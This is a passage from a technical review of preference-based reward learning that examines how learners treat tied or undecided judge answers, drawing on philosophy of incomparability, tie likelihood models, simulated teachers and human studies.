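| B | 1.1 m | middle |
| C | 1.2 m | lowest |

The rater prefers A to B and B to C on height, but C to A on distance. Each answer follows the instructions, but no reward function can reproduce all three.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Philosophers disagree about why a judge cannot decide when the cause is something other than a difference too small to notice. Raz holds that the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equal, and there is no further fact about how they rank. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, give the example of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the French resistance in England and caring for his elderly mother. They argue that ignorance isn't the problem, since studying the options or asking experts wouldn't settle the matter. They add that if some options are incommensurable,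 real numbers cannot accurately represent their values. A reward model assigns a real number to every segment, so it ranks every pair, including those for which the judge has no ranking.

Other philosophers deny that incomparability exists. Some hold that the careers do have a ranking, which we don't know and perhaps cannot find out. Others argue from the logic of comparatives that, for any two items, one must be at least as good as the other. Incomparability also poses a problem for rational choice, because it leaves a person who has to pick with no comparison to act on.

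Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but argues that they may still be comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference along one dimension cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so she works back up the series and concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

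*Parity and Comparability* objects that the premise about small differences begs the question because it rules out almost all incomparability from the start. Luce's cups are another reason for caution, because steps that make no difference individually can add up to a large difference.

John Broome thinks "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is. Some people are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for others the word's meaning doesn't settle the question. Likewise, it may be indeterminate whether the lawyer's career is better, worse or equally good. Raz's first premise, that neither career is better, would then be indeterminate rather than true.

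Broome also argues that vagueness and incomparability can't coexist. He compares a range of legal careers, from dreadful to superb, with a single musical career. If those in the middle were incomparable with it, the edges of that zone would presumably be vague. Near the upper edge, it would be false that the musical career is better, and indeterminate whether the legal one is. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that in such a case the legal career is better. That removes the vague edge, and since sharp edges are hard to believe in, he rejects the incomparable zone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle controversial and lists several published counterexamples, which weaken the argument. The vagueness reading doesn't depend on the principle. It is also attractive for its simplicity, since everyone already accepts that words can be vague. Chang replies that the hardest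 comparisons are not borderline cases of a vague word.

A learner should infer different things depending on why the judge cannot decide. If the difference between two items is below the judge's threshold, a single reward function can still describe the judge's values, and the judge simply cannot detect so small a difference. If the ranking is vague, several reward functions may fit the judge's values equally well, so the learner has reason to keep a range of weights instead of choosing one. Parity is harder to represent with a reward function. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two items as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Two judges could then give opposite answers without either making a mistake, and averaging their answers into a tie would misdescribe both.

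### The answer options that experiments offer

Judges have only one or two buttons to express all this. The table shows which answer a judge would give for each kind of pair in three well-documented cases.

| Pair | Christiano and colleagues: human raters | Lee and colleagues: simulated teacher | Kadokawa and colleagues: human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks the same | "tie" | equal | "Can't decide" |
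| Different but equally good | "tie" | equal | "Can't decide" |
| Both fail | "tie" | skip | "Can't decide" |
| No exchange rate | "can't tell" | does not arise | "Can't decide" |
| Judge cannot assess it | "can't tell" | does not arise | "Can't decide" |

Christiano and colleagues told raters to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For a task where a pendulum should point upwards, they told raters to expect many ties between fallen pendulums and many "can't tells" when the pendulum was off the side of the screen. The paper describes a tie as meaning "equally good", which is broader than looking the same. A rater who saw two clearly different but equally good clips had to work out which button applied. The choice mattered because the learner kept the ties and discarded the "can't tells". Knox and colleagues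 offered similar options, "same" and "can't tell", and also excluded the "can't tells".

Lee and colleagues' simulated teacher answers "equal" to near-ties and can skip a query when neither segment shows the desired behaviour. It checks for a skip first, so it discards pairs of equally bad segments. In the 2017 study, by contrast, raters' ties between fallen pendulums stayed in the data. In discussing their results, Lee and colleagues describe skipped queries as ones with similar behaviours, which doesn't match the rule in their algorithm.

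A simulated teacher compares exact returns, each of which already combines every criterion into one number. Its undecided answers therefore never come from missing information or uncertainty about how to weigh one criterion against another, as a person's can. An algorithm that works well with a simulated teacher's undecided answers may work less well with a person's.

Kadokawa and colleagues gave people three buttons, labelled "Left is better", "Right is better" and "Can't decide". Participants judged which of two robots came closer to a reference video in body height and tilt, and they could prioritise the two features as they liked. If one robot was too low and the other too tilted, "Can't decide" might mean that the two errors seemed equally bad or that the participant had no way to weigh them. The method stores the same label for equal preference and difficulty in ranking, so the data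 do not separate indistinguishable trajectories from indistinguishable preferences.

That loss is tolerable if the learner only has to predict whether a judge will answer. It matters more when a designer wants fewer undecided answers. Clips that look the same need more varied behaviour, but the robots at 37 and 53 cm already differ by 16 cm, and more extreme versions of both would still leave a tie. An off-screen pendulum needs a better camera angle. When the judge has no way to weigh one quality against another, the designer can set priorities in the instructions, as Christiano and colleagues did when they ranked distance above height for Hopper, but the learner then picks up the designer's priorities as well as the judge's.

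## What the learner does with an undecided answer

The cross-entropy loss requires a winner, and a judge who clicks "Can't decide" doesn't supply one. Some designers handle these answers in one of four ways, each based on a different assumption about what the judge meant. Others don't offer the button.

| Treatment | Loss for an undecided answer | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the query | none | The answer says nothing about the returns |
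| Soft label of 0.5 | −½ log P(A over B) − ½ log P(B over A) | The returns are equal |
| Third outcome | −log P(tie) | The returns differ by too little for the judge to notice |
| Second model | −log(1 − D(A, B)) | The pair itself reveals whether a judge can decide |

In the last row, D(A, B) is a second model's estimate of the chance that the judge will name a winner.

A learner that discards undecided queries fits its reward model only to the decided answers. In the algorithm printed in Lee and colleagues' paper, a query that the simulated teacher skips still counts towards the session's quota.

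The soft label replaces the usual y of 1 or 0 with 0.5, so the answer counts as half a vote for each segment. The loss is then lowest when the reward model predicts even odds, which it does only if the two returns are equal. Lee and colleagues use this label whenever their teacher answers "equal". *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) moves the predicted returns of a tied pair together more directly, by adding their squared difference, multiplied by a small weight, to the loss.

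Kadokawa and colleagues train their reward model only on decided answers. They also train a second model, D, on every answer, with a target of 1 if the judge named a winner and 0 otherwise. An undecided answer therefore affects the reward model only indirectly, by changing which pairs the learner asks about next.

### A tie as a third outcome

To model ties explicitly, the learner needs a formula for how often they occur. Krishnan (1977), in *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models*, added a minimum perceivable difference to the binary logit model, which is the Bradley–Terry model under another name. Bıyık and colleagues built on this for their "About Equal" button. Write t for the tie threshold and d for the difference in return, R(A) − R(B). Then

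P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(t + d))

P(tie) = (exp(2t) − 1) · P(A wins) · P(B wins)

These formulas can be read as Luce's semiorder with noise. The judge perceives the true difference plus a random error, names A if the sum is above t, names B if it is below −t, and otherwise calls a tie. If the error has a logistic distribution, this gives the three formulas. At t = 0 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

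With a threshold of 1 and equal returns, each segment wins with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27, so the judge names a winner 54% of the time and calls a tie 46% of the time. Even when A's return is higher by 3, which is a large difference, the judge calls a tie 10% of the time, while A wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 and B with probability 1/(1 + e⁴) = 0.02.

The statisticians Rao and Kupper had published the same model in 1967 in a different notation. In the form that Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, apply to language models, the chance that A wins is

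exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + θ · exp R(B))

where θ is at least 1. Dividing the top and bottom by exp R(A) gives 1/(1 + θ · exp(−d)), which is the formula of Bıyık and colleagues with θ = exp(t). A threshold of 1 corresponds to a θ of about 2.72.

Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, he wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. This gives

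P(A wins) = exp(d/2) / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

where ν controls how common ties are. Davidson's model also satisfies the choice axiom, which says that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. Here that means that adding a tie button takes votes from A and B in proportion, and the odds of A against B stay at exp(d), as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the threshold model the button takes proportionally more votes from the weaker segment.

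The table compares the two models with ν set to 1.72, so that both predict the same share of ties when the returns are equal.

| Return difference in A's favour | Threshold model: A / tie / B | Davidson: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% / 46% / 27% | 27% / 46% / 27% |
| 1 | 50% / 38% / 12% | 41% / 43% / 15% |
| 3 | 88% / 10% / 2% | 70% / 27% / 3% |

As the difference in return grows, the probability of a tie falls more slowly in Davidson's model than in Rao and Kupper's. A learner can partly compensate by scaling up the returns, because comparisons don't fix the scale of the reward. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* describes the two models as treating wins and ties similarly.

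Both models cover only two options. *Thresholds and Transitivity in Stochastic Consumer Choice* extends Krishnan's thresholds to larger sets. Bıyık and colleagues point out that with more than two options, the judge would also have to indicate which ones are hard to tell apart.

### How strongly a tie pulls two returns together

Suppose the reward model currently predicts a return 0.5 higher for A than for B, and the judge calls a tie. The gradient of the loss with respect to this difference, d, shows how strongly the tie pulls the two predicted returns together.

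For the soft label, the gradient is P(A over B) − 0.5. When A's predicted reward exceeds B's by 0.5, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A wins with probability 0.62, so the gradient is 0.12.

For the third outcome, the logarithm turns the product in P(tie) into a sum. Apart from a constant, the loss is −log P(A wins) − log P(B wins). The gradient of the first term is −(1 − P(A wins)) and that of the second is 1 − P(B wins), so together they come to

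P(A wins) − P(B wins)

With a threshold of 1, the two probabilities are 0.38 and 0.18, and the pull is 0.20. The pull falls to 0.11 with a threshold of 2 and to 0.05 with a threshold of 3.

| Treatment of the tie | Pull at a difference of 0.5 | Pull at a difference of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard, or second model only | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Third outcome, threshold 1 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
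| Third outcome, threshold 2 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Third outcome, threshold 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Squared difference, weight 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The pull weakens as the threshold widens because the judge calls ties across a wider range of differences. With a threshold of 1, the judge calls a tie on 46% of pairs with equal returns but only 10% of pairs whose returns differ by 3, so a tie is 4.6 times as likely when the returns are equal. With a threshold of 3, the shares are 91% and 50%, a ratio of only 1.8. A tie from this second judge is weak evidence that the returns are equal, since the judge would probably also have called a tie if the returns differed somewhat.

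Decided answers have the opposite effect. If the judge picks A when the model already predicts a return 0.5 higher for A than for B, the plain Bradley–Terry loss pushes the two returns apart with a force of 0.38. The threshold model pushes with a force of 0.62 at a threshold of 1 and 0.92 at a threshold of 3. The push is stronger because a judge who readily calls ties has presumably seen a clear difference when they do pick a winner.

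The soft label has no setting for how readily the judge calls a tie. When the two returns are close, it pulls them together about as hard as the threshold model does with a threshold of 1.8, which describes a judge who calls a tie on about 70% of pairs with equal returns. That pull is too weak for a judge who calls fewer ties and too strong for one who calls more. The squared difference has no threshold either, but its weight can be adjusted for a similar purpose. Its pull grows in proportion to the difference and has no upper limit, whereas the soft label's never exceeds 0.5 and the tie likelihood's never exceeds 1.

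### When the judge has to choose

Many datasets contain no ties because the interface didn't allow them. Liu, Ge and Zhu note that this is the convention in language-model training, where labellers must say which of two answers is better. The designer gets a usable label from every query and doesn't have to interpret "Can't decide". How informative the labels are depends on how judges choose when they see no clear winner.

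Suppose a judge who cannot decide flips a coin. If the reward model scores A 0.5 higher than B, a vote for A pushes the returns apart by 0.38 and a vote for B pulls them together by 0.62. On average, the votes pull the returns together by 0.12, the same as the soft label does, so a coin flip is a soft label with noise added. The noise averages out if the learner collects many answers about similar pairs, but a learner with a few hundred queries may ask about each kind of pair only once or twice.

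Coin flips also distort the reward a learner would infer from unlimited data. Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that judges follow the threshold model and guess whenever they would have called a tie. Guessing adds half of P(tie) to each side's share of the votes. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares always gives a smaller difference in return than the true one. The table gives the results of the same reasoning for the other treatments, for a judge with a threshold of 1.

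| What happens to ties | Inferred difference when the true one is 0.5 | Inferred difference when the true one is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner models them with the right threshold | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Judge must choose and guesses | 0.40 | 2.61 |
| Learner uses a soft label of 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.61 |
| Learner discards them | 0.73 | 3.89 |

Guessing shrinks the small difference by about 20% and the large one by 13%, which distorts the reward. Shrinking every difference by the same proportion would be harmless, because the reward's scale is arbitrary. A wider threshold makes the distortion much worse. At a threshold of 3, a true difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.09 and one of 3 shrinks to 1.1, so fine distinctions between good behaviours almost disappear.

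Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that the effect matters because most differences in real data are small. They cite an earlier study that fitted ten reward models to an Anthropic dataset. For 83.6% of the pairs, the average difference in reward between the chosen and the rejected answer lay between −0.6 and 2.94. For datasets without ties, they build the expected shrinkage into the loss so that the fitted model recovers the original differences. In a separate experiment, they had language models add tie labels to an existing dataset, and fine-tuning with the threshold model beat fine-tuning with plain Bradley–Terry. They had no data with ties labelled by people.

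The shrinkage depends on the judge choosing at random when undecided. A judge who leans slightly towards A but would have called a tie may well pick A when forced to choose. In the noisy-semiorder reading of the threshold model, a judge who always follows such a lean names A whenever the perceived difference is above zero. This happens with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, so forcing a choice does not distort the inferred differences. Real judges probably sometimes guess and sometimes follow a lean, depending on why they cannot decide. For example, a judge may have a faint impression to go on when comparing two walking speeds, but has none when comparing two unfamiliar drug doses.

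Researchers who survey consumers face the same choice. *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys* recommends an explicit indifference option, so that respondents don't have to choose between alternatives they find equally attractive. Using synthetic and real data, it finds that models without thresholds can give wrong estimates and predictions when people do have thresholds. It also lets the threshold vary between people and with the conditions of the choice, whereas the formulas above use one value for everyone.

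### What the extra button does to the answers

In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, users with an "About Equal" option and a threshold of 1 consistently gave fewer wrong answers than users who had to choose. Part of the reduction comes from users choosing less often. When the returns differ by 0.5, a simulated user who must choose picks the worse of the two 38% of the time and the better 62% of the time. With the "About Equal" option, the user picks the worse 18% of the time, picks the better 38% of the time, and answers "About Equal" the other 44%. Among the decided answers, the share that are correct rises only from 62% to 67%.

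The learner still gains overall from a tie option. For example, if two equally likely hypotheses put opposite options ahead by 3, the answer yields 0.72 bits of information without a tie option and 0.77 bits with one at a threshold of 1. The user calls a tie 10% of the time, which gives no evidence for either hypothesis, but a decided answer shifts the odds between them to 98/2 rather than 95/5.

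The option also helps volume removal, but only to a limited extent. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a pair of identical clips is no longer the best possible query under that rule. At a threshold of 1, however, such a pair still scores 0.64 out of a possible 0.67, which is higher than the 0.59 for the informative query just described. Information gain still gives identical clips a score of zero.

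Lee and colleagues compared an "oracle" teacher, which always names the segment with the higher return, however small the difference, with two equally accurate teachers that each differ from it in one respect. The "Equal" teacher can call two segments equal when their returns are close, and the "Skip" teacher can skip a pair of poor segments. Surprisingly, on the four-legged walking task, Quadruped, agents trained with either of these teachers did better than those trained with the oracle.

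A likely explanation is that training on the oracle's answers to close pairs makes the reward model exaggerate small differences. The Bradley–Terry loss treats every choice as evidence of a clear difference. If the model predicts equal returns and the oracle picks a slightly better segment, the loss pushes the predicted returns apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.5, just as it would for a large difference. A soft label leaves them equal. This explanation fits the Skip teacher less well, because that teacher drops pairs with low returns rather than pairs with similar returns. Its advantage may come from concentrating training on segments in which the robot does something useful. Lee and colleagues single out Quadruped as a hard task and make no such claim for all four of their tasks, so the result shows that perfect labels aren't always best, but not that ties generally help.

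Unlike simulated teachers, people can get tired or annoyed. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) asked people what they thought of an "About Equal" button, though the study was mainly about a slider. Participants trained a Fetch robot to serve a drink, and their preferences could cover the choice of drink, the height of the path, the speed and whether the robot moved the drink over or behind a pan. The slider let them show how much they preferred one video to another. The alternative was to choose the first video, the second or "About Equal", which the researchers model as a slider with only three positions.

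In two experiments with 18 and 14 participants, people found the three-way choice slightly but consistently easier than the slider (p < 0.01), and they didn't rate the slider as significantly more expressive. But after ten queries, the reward learned from slider answers predicted the participant's answers to ten further queries better than the reward learned from three-way choices did (p < 0.001). Those further answers were also given on the slider, which may favour the reward learned from slider answers. Participants were about equally satisfied with the robot's final behaviour under both methods.

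Wilde and colleagues suggest that an "About Equal" button makes choosing even easier than a plain comparison does. This is plausible, but their study did not measure how much easier, because its participants never faced a forced choice between two videos. The 2019 user study by Bıyık and colleagues could not measure this either, because it used only forced choices.

### Keeping ties or throwing them away

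The first argument against discarding an undecided answer is that it loses information. Suppose a learner gives even odds to two hypotheses, one that two segments are equal and the other that the first is ahead by 3. If a judge with a threshold of 1 calls a tie, the odds shift to 82/18 in favour of equality. A learner that discards the answer stays at even odds and has still used a query.

Discarding undecided answers also skews the sample, because the answers that remain come disproportionately from pairs that are far apart or that the judge happened to perceive as far apart. As the last table shows, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them exaggerates the differences, giving 0.73 instead of 0.5. The size of this bias depends on which model of ties is right. Under Davidson's model, the odds among decided answers are the same as they would be without a tie button, so discarding ties introduces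 no bias and only wastes the queries that produced them.

An agent that learns mainly from decided answers can perform very poorly when ties are common. Liu, Xu and colleagues studied a task called Point_mass_easy, in which an agent steers a ball to a target. Early on, most attempts fail and earn nothing. With a budget of 400 queries, the simulated teacher gave fewer than 20 decided answers. A standard PEBBLE agent, which the paper describes as learning mainly from decided answers, ended with an average return of 1.25. When the team added its squared-difference loss for tied pairs, the average rose to 677. The reward model had been assigning different values to equally worthless attempts, which can lead an agent to pursue one kind of failure over another. Training on the ties removes these differences.

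Across ten tasks and four existing algorithms, the added loss raised the average return by 27%, excluding extreme cases such as this one. The results are noisy because each figure averages five runs that varied widely. The team also used different weights for the loss in some combinations of task and algorithm.

Bıyık and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in their appendix. They simulated 100 users who could all answer "About Equal", and had the learner either use those answers or ignore them and remove the query from the pool. With both volume removal and information gain, using the answers improved learning in the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks but made very little difference in the abstract linear system. The learner knew the users' threshold in these simulations, which gave it an advantage. In a further test, each simulated user had a random threshold between 0 and 2 that the learner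 had to infer. It did worse than when it knew the threshold, but still better than when it learned from forced choices.

All of these ties come from simulated teachers, for whom a tie means that the returns are close. The main argument for discarding undecided answers is that people often give them for other reasons. Using a label of 0.5 for two falling robots, or for a complete medical answer against a clear one, treats the two as equal when the judge never said they were. The threshold model makes a milder version of the same mistake, because it still treats a tie as evidence that the returns are close. If the learner discards an undecided answer, later queries can still supply the missing information, but a false label of equality weakens the effect of any later answer that contradicts it.

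Some evidence from people supports this. In chatbot arenas, users see answers from two language models and vote for one or declare a draw, and a rating system updates both models' scores. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that on three real-world datasets, where 30–40% of the votes were draws, ignoring draws when updating scores improved predictions of later outcomes by 1–3%. It questions the assumption that a draw means two models are equally good, and recommends taking the properties of the user's question into account. *Polyrating* (2024) compared the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models with the simpler method of counting a draw as half a win for each side, which corresponds to the soft label. On data from Chatbot Arena, the more complex models predicted no better, but the comparison is difficult because those models also have to predict draws.

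These results apply only partly to reward learning. An arena estimates one score per chatbot across all prompts, so a draw on a question that both answer easily reveals little about the gap between them. A reward model assigns a value to each segment, and a tie is about the two segments being compared. Arenas also collect many decided votes, so discarding draws does less harm there than in training a robot with 400 queries.

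The two sides are mostly talking about different kinds of answer. Keeping an undecided answer helps the learner if the judge means "equally good", but a 0.5 label wrongly records a tie if the judge means "I can't compare these". Separate buttons for the two, as in the 2017 experiments, let the learner treat them differently, provided that judges use the buttons as instructed.

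## How the threshold of discriminability is set

The tie models require a value for the tie threshold, which affects how much information a tie gives the learner. In experiments with simulated teachers, the threshold also determines how many queries go undecided, so a wide threshold can make a task unlearnable and a narrow one can make it look easier than it would be with people. Most researchers set the threshold by rule, a few have measured it in people, and one team has the learner infer it for each judge.

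### A point on a curve

Psychologists call the smallest difference that a person can reliably perceive a just-noticeable difference. To measure it, an experimenter might hand someone two weights many times, ask which is heavier and record how often the answer is right. When the weights are almost equal, the person guesses and is right about half the time. As the difference grows, the success rate rises gradually towards 100%. The curve has no point where differences suddenly become noticeable, so the experimenter picks a threshold by convention, often the difference at which the person is right 75% of the time. For a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the 75% threshold is a difference in return of 1.1, and the 95% threshold is 2.9.

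If the judge may decline to answer, a second curve gives the discrimination rate, which is the share of queries the judge decides. Bıyık and colleagues call the threshold *t* in their tie model the "minimum perceivable difference", but it too is only a point on a curve. When the difference in return equals *t*, the judge names the better option exactly half the time. The judge often names a winner at smaller differences and sometimes declines at larger ones.

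The steepness of the curve depends on the judge's sharpness β. With β included, the chance that A wins becomes 1 / (1 + exp(*t* − β*d*)), and the halfway point is at *d* = *t*/β. The table compares two judges who share a halfway point of 1. Label accuracy is the share of decided answers that name the better option.

| Difference in return | Gradual judge (β = 1, *t* = 1): discrimination rate / label accuracy | Sharp judge (β = 10, *t* = 10): discrimination rate / label accuracy |
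|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% / – | under 1% / – |
| 0.5 | 56% / 67% | 1% / over 99% |
| 1 | 62% / 81% | 50% / over 99% |
| 1.5 | 70% / 89% | 99% / over 99% |
| 3 | 90% / 98% | over 99% / over 99% |

If β and *t* grow together without limit, the curve becomes a step. The judge then never names a winner below the threshold and never errs above it. Simulated teachers that give undecided answers usually use this step function.

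### Thresholds set by rule

The Equal and Skip teachers of Lee and colleagues decline to name a winner when the true returns meet these conditions:

Equal: |R(A) − R(B)| < δ

Skip: max(R(A), R(B)) < δ

Every task has its own reward scale, so no single δ would suit them all. The team therefore links δ to how well the agent is currently doing:

δ = 0.1 × (segment length / episode length) × average return per episode

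Suppose a segment covers 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode and the current policy earns 600 per episode. An average segment then earns 30, and δ is a tenth of that, or 3. The Equal teacher labels returns of 30 and 28 a tie but picks 30 over 26. The Skip teacher picks the higher return in both pairs but discards a pair with returns of 2 and 1.

The rule resembles Weber's law, the finding that the just-noticeable difference is roughly a fixed fraction of the quantity being judged. Someone who needs a difference of 2 grams to tell weights of about 100 grams apart will need about 4 grams at 200. But in Weber's law the threshold scales with the things being compared, whereas δ scales with the agent's average return. With an average of 300 per episode, δ is 1.5 and the Equal teacher prefers a segment worth 22 to one worth 20. When the average reaches 600, δ is 3 and the same teacher calls the same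 pair a tie.

The teacher also detects the smallest differences when the agent performs worst. At an average return of 20 per episode, δ is 0.1, so the teacher picks a winner in many pairs of clips that show the agent flailing. People would probably call more ties at this stage, as Christiano and colleagues expected them to for clips of fallen pendulums.

Two papers from an overlapping team define simulated judges of their own, each to test a method for choosing pairs that a judge can tell apart. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, study learning from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. Their teacher skips a query when

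|R(A) − R(B)| < ε × segment length × average reward per step in the dataset

The product of the last two factors is the return of an average segment, so this is the Equal condition with a different multiplier. Lee and colleagues used 0.1, whereas *CLARIFY* uses 0.5 and 0.7, and its teacher discards the query instead of recording a tie. The paper calls ε the "skip rate", but ε isn't the share of queries that the teacher skips. At ε = 0.5, on a task where a robot arm hammers a nail, the teacher skipped from 37% to 87% of queries, depending on how the learner chose them.

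*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) applies the threshold to whole episodes. If the returns of the two episodes that the segments come from differ by at most ε times the average return of the ten latest episodes, the teacher picks a winner at random. Otherwise it picks the segment with the higher return. The paper calls ε the "error rate", although a random pick is right half the time. It tests values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The next table applies all these rules to an agent that earns 600 per episode on average, again with 50-step segments and 1,000-step episodes.

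| Simulated judge | What it compares with the threshold | Threshold | Answer below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Equal | Difference between segment returns | 3 | Tie |
| Lee and colleagues, Skip | The higher of the two segment returns | 3 | Discard |
| *CLARIFY* | Difference between segment returns | 15 or 21 | Discard |
| *S-EPOA* | Difference between episode returns | 60, 120 or 180 | Random winner |

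*S-EPOA* justifies comparing episodes on the grounds that people judge a policy by its overall effectiveness, but the judge in a query sees only a short clip. Suppose one walking robot falls over halfway through its episode and another walks to the end. Clips from their first few seconds may look identical, yet the teacher still labels them correctly because the episodes have very different returns. Conversely, if two episodes each earn 600, the teacher chooses at random even when one clip shows a robot walking and the other shows one lying on the floor, a query few people would find hard.

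None of these multipliers is based on measurements of people, and a wide threshold can determine the outcome of an experiment. For three of its tasks, *CLARIFY* used better datasets than an earlier benchmark had, so that the skip rule would not make every method fail.

### Thresholds measured on people

Kadokawa and colleagues measured people's discrimination rate before choosing thresholds for their simulated judge. They trained 25 policies for a simulated four-legged robot, one for each combination of five body heights and five tilts, and selected 105 queries from the 300 possible pairs to cover a range of difficulties. Five participants compared videos of the robot with a reference video in which it kept its body level, at a height of 45 cm. All five answered the same queries in random order, taking about 7 seconds per query and roughly 12 minutes in all.

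To score the difficulty of a pair, the team first computes each robot's error. It expresses the deviations in height and tilt as fractions of their full ranges, 40 cm and 20°, and combines them:

error = (|height − 45 cm| / 40 cm + |tilt| / 20°) / √2

The score for a pair is the gap between the two errors. A level robot at 53 cm has an error of 0.14, and a robot at 53 cm tilted by 4° has an error of 0.28, so the pair's score is 0.14. Level robots at 37 and 53 cm have equal errors, so their score is zero.

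For the pairs with the smallest gaps, participants answered "Can't decide" about 60% of the time. They named a winner more often as the gap grew, and all five always did so above 0.4. When they named a winner, they chose the robot with the smaller error more than 80% of the time at every level, and always above 0.3. The team set three thresholds for its simulated judge: "Small" at 0.2, "Medium" at 0.3 and "Large" at 0.4. The judge always gives an undecided answer when the gap is below the chosen threshold and always names the better robot when the gap is above it.

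The largest of these values is at the top of the measured curve, where nobody declined. A conventional just-noticeable difference would be much smaller. As a rough check, if the threshold model is set to give a discrimination rate of 40% at a gap of zero and 98% at a gap of 0.4, it predicts that people name the better robot half the time at a gap of about 0.1, or 6 cm of body height.

The study also had few distinct error levels. The five heights and five tilts give each robot one of five errors, from 0 to 0.57 in steps of 0.14. Apart from small deviations left over from training, the gaps must therefore be close to 0, 0.14, 0.28, 0.42 or 0.57. No pair falls clearly between 0.3 and 0.4, so the answers can't show whether the Medium or the Large threshold is better.

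Some answers counted as wrong may not be mistakes, because the formula weights height and tilt equally and participants didn't have to. Someone who cares mostly about height would prefer a robot at 45 cm with a tilt of 8° to a level one at 53 cm. The formula gives the first an error of 0.28 and the second 0.14, so that answer counts as wrong.

The two papers by Mu and colleagues measured how accuracy varied with the difference in return between clips. In both, the authors acted as judges, watching clips of 1.5 seconds (50 steps) and choosing the one that better met a written objective. In *S-EPOA*, they labelled 60 queries at each return difference, and their choices agreed with the true reward less often as the returns got closer.

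In *CLARIFY*, judges could also skip unclear queries. Mu and colleagues tested return differences of 300, 100 and 10 on two robot-arm tasks, turning a dial and hammering a nail, and differences of 30, 10 and 1 on walker-walk, in which a two-legged robot walks. Judges answered 20 queries per difference across three random seeds. As the difference grew, they named a winner more often and agreed with the true reward more often. Rewards reach at most 10 per step in the arm tasks and 1 in walker-walk, so in every task the three differences are 60%, 20% and 2% of the most a segment can earn.

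These experiments support the assumption behind all the simulated teachers, that people find it harder to compare segments with similar returns. They don't validate any particular multiplier, because they tested only three widely spaced levels. The judges also knew the tasks well, and their written instructions followed the structure of the reward. In walker-walk, for instance, judges first compared how stably the robots stood, then how fast or smoothly they moved, then how upright they were. People without such instructions would probably agree with the true reward less often.

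### Fitting a threshold to each judge

The remaining option is to let the learner infer the threshold from the judge's answers. In their main simulations, Bıyık and colleagues fixed the threshold at 1, on a scale where each feature has unit variance under random actions and the vector of reward weights has length 1. If the features are uncorrelated and roughly normal, about half of all random pairs differ in reward by less than 1.

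Their appendix drops the assumption that the learner knows this value. It collects the unknown properties of the judge, such as the threshold *t* and the sharpness β, into a list ν. The learner keeps a joint distribution over the reward weights and ν, and updates it with every answer. A query's score is the amount of information its answer would give about the reward weights, averaged over the plausible values of ν. Information about the threshold itself does not count toward the score, since the aim is to learn the reward.

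Learning the returns and the judge's threshold together is harder because a tie can mean either that the returns are close or that the judge is reluctant to name a winner. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 50% chance that two segments have the same return and a 50% chance that their returns differ by 3. It also thinks the judge's threshold is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. The judge then calls a tie.

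| Hypothesis | Weight before | Chance of a tie | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal returns, threshold 0.5 | 25% | 24% | 14% |
| Equal returns, threshold 3 | 25% | 91% | 53% |
| Returns differ by 3, threshold 0.5 | 25% | 5% | 3% |
| Returns differ by 3, threshold 3 | 25% | 50% | 29% |

The learner now assigns a 68% probability to the returns being equal. If the threshold had been known from the start to be 0.5, the same tie would have raised that probability to 84%. The learner also now assigns an 83% probability to the judge being the reluctant one. To separate the two explanations further, it needs answers about pairs whose difference in return is already well estimated. If the judge also calls ties on those pairs, the threshold must be wide.

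A designer could collect such answers before training, as Kadokawa and colleagues did, but their 105 queries per person would use a large part of a budget of a few hundred. Inferring the threshold during training requires no extra queries, though early estimates will be poor. Bıyık and colleagues tested this inference only on simulated users, whose answers followed the same tie model that the learner used.

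### How well simulated judges match people

*CLARIFY* trained agents on walker-walk with both the simulated teacher and human judges, so the two can be compared directly. It chose queries either with its own method or by ensemble disagreement. In the human experiment, each method had three runs of 100 queries. The simulated teacher's figures are for a skip rate of 0.5.

| How the learner chose queries | Discrimination rate: simulated / human | Label accuracy: simulated / human |
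|---|---|---|
| *CLARIFY* | 47% / 63% | 100% / 87% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 16% / 53% | 100% / 67% |

The simulated teacher seems far too reluctant to name a winner on pairs selected by disagreement. It named one in 16% of them, always correctly. The human judges named one in 53%, and a third of those answers were wrong, so they still gave more than twice as many correct answers as the teacher. The comparison is inexact because the two kinds of judge did not see the same pairs, and the human figures varied by several percentage points between runs.

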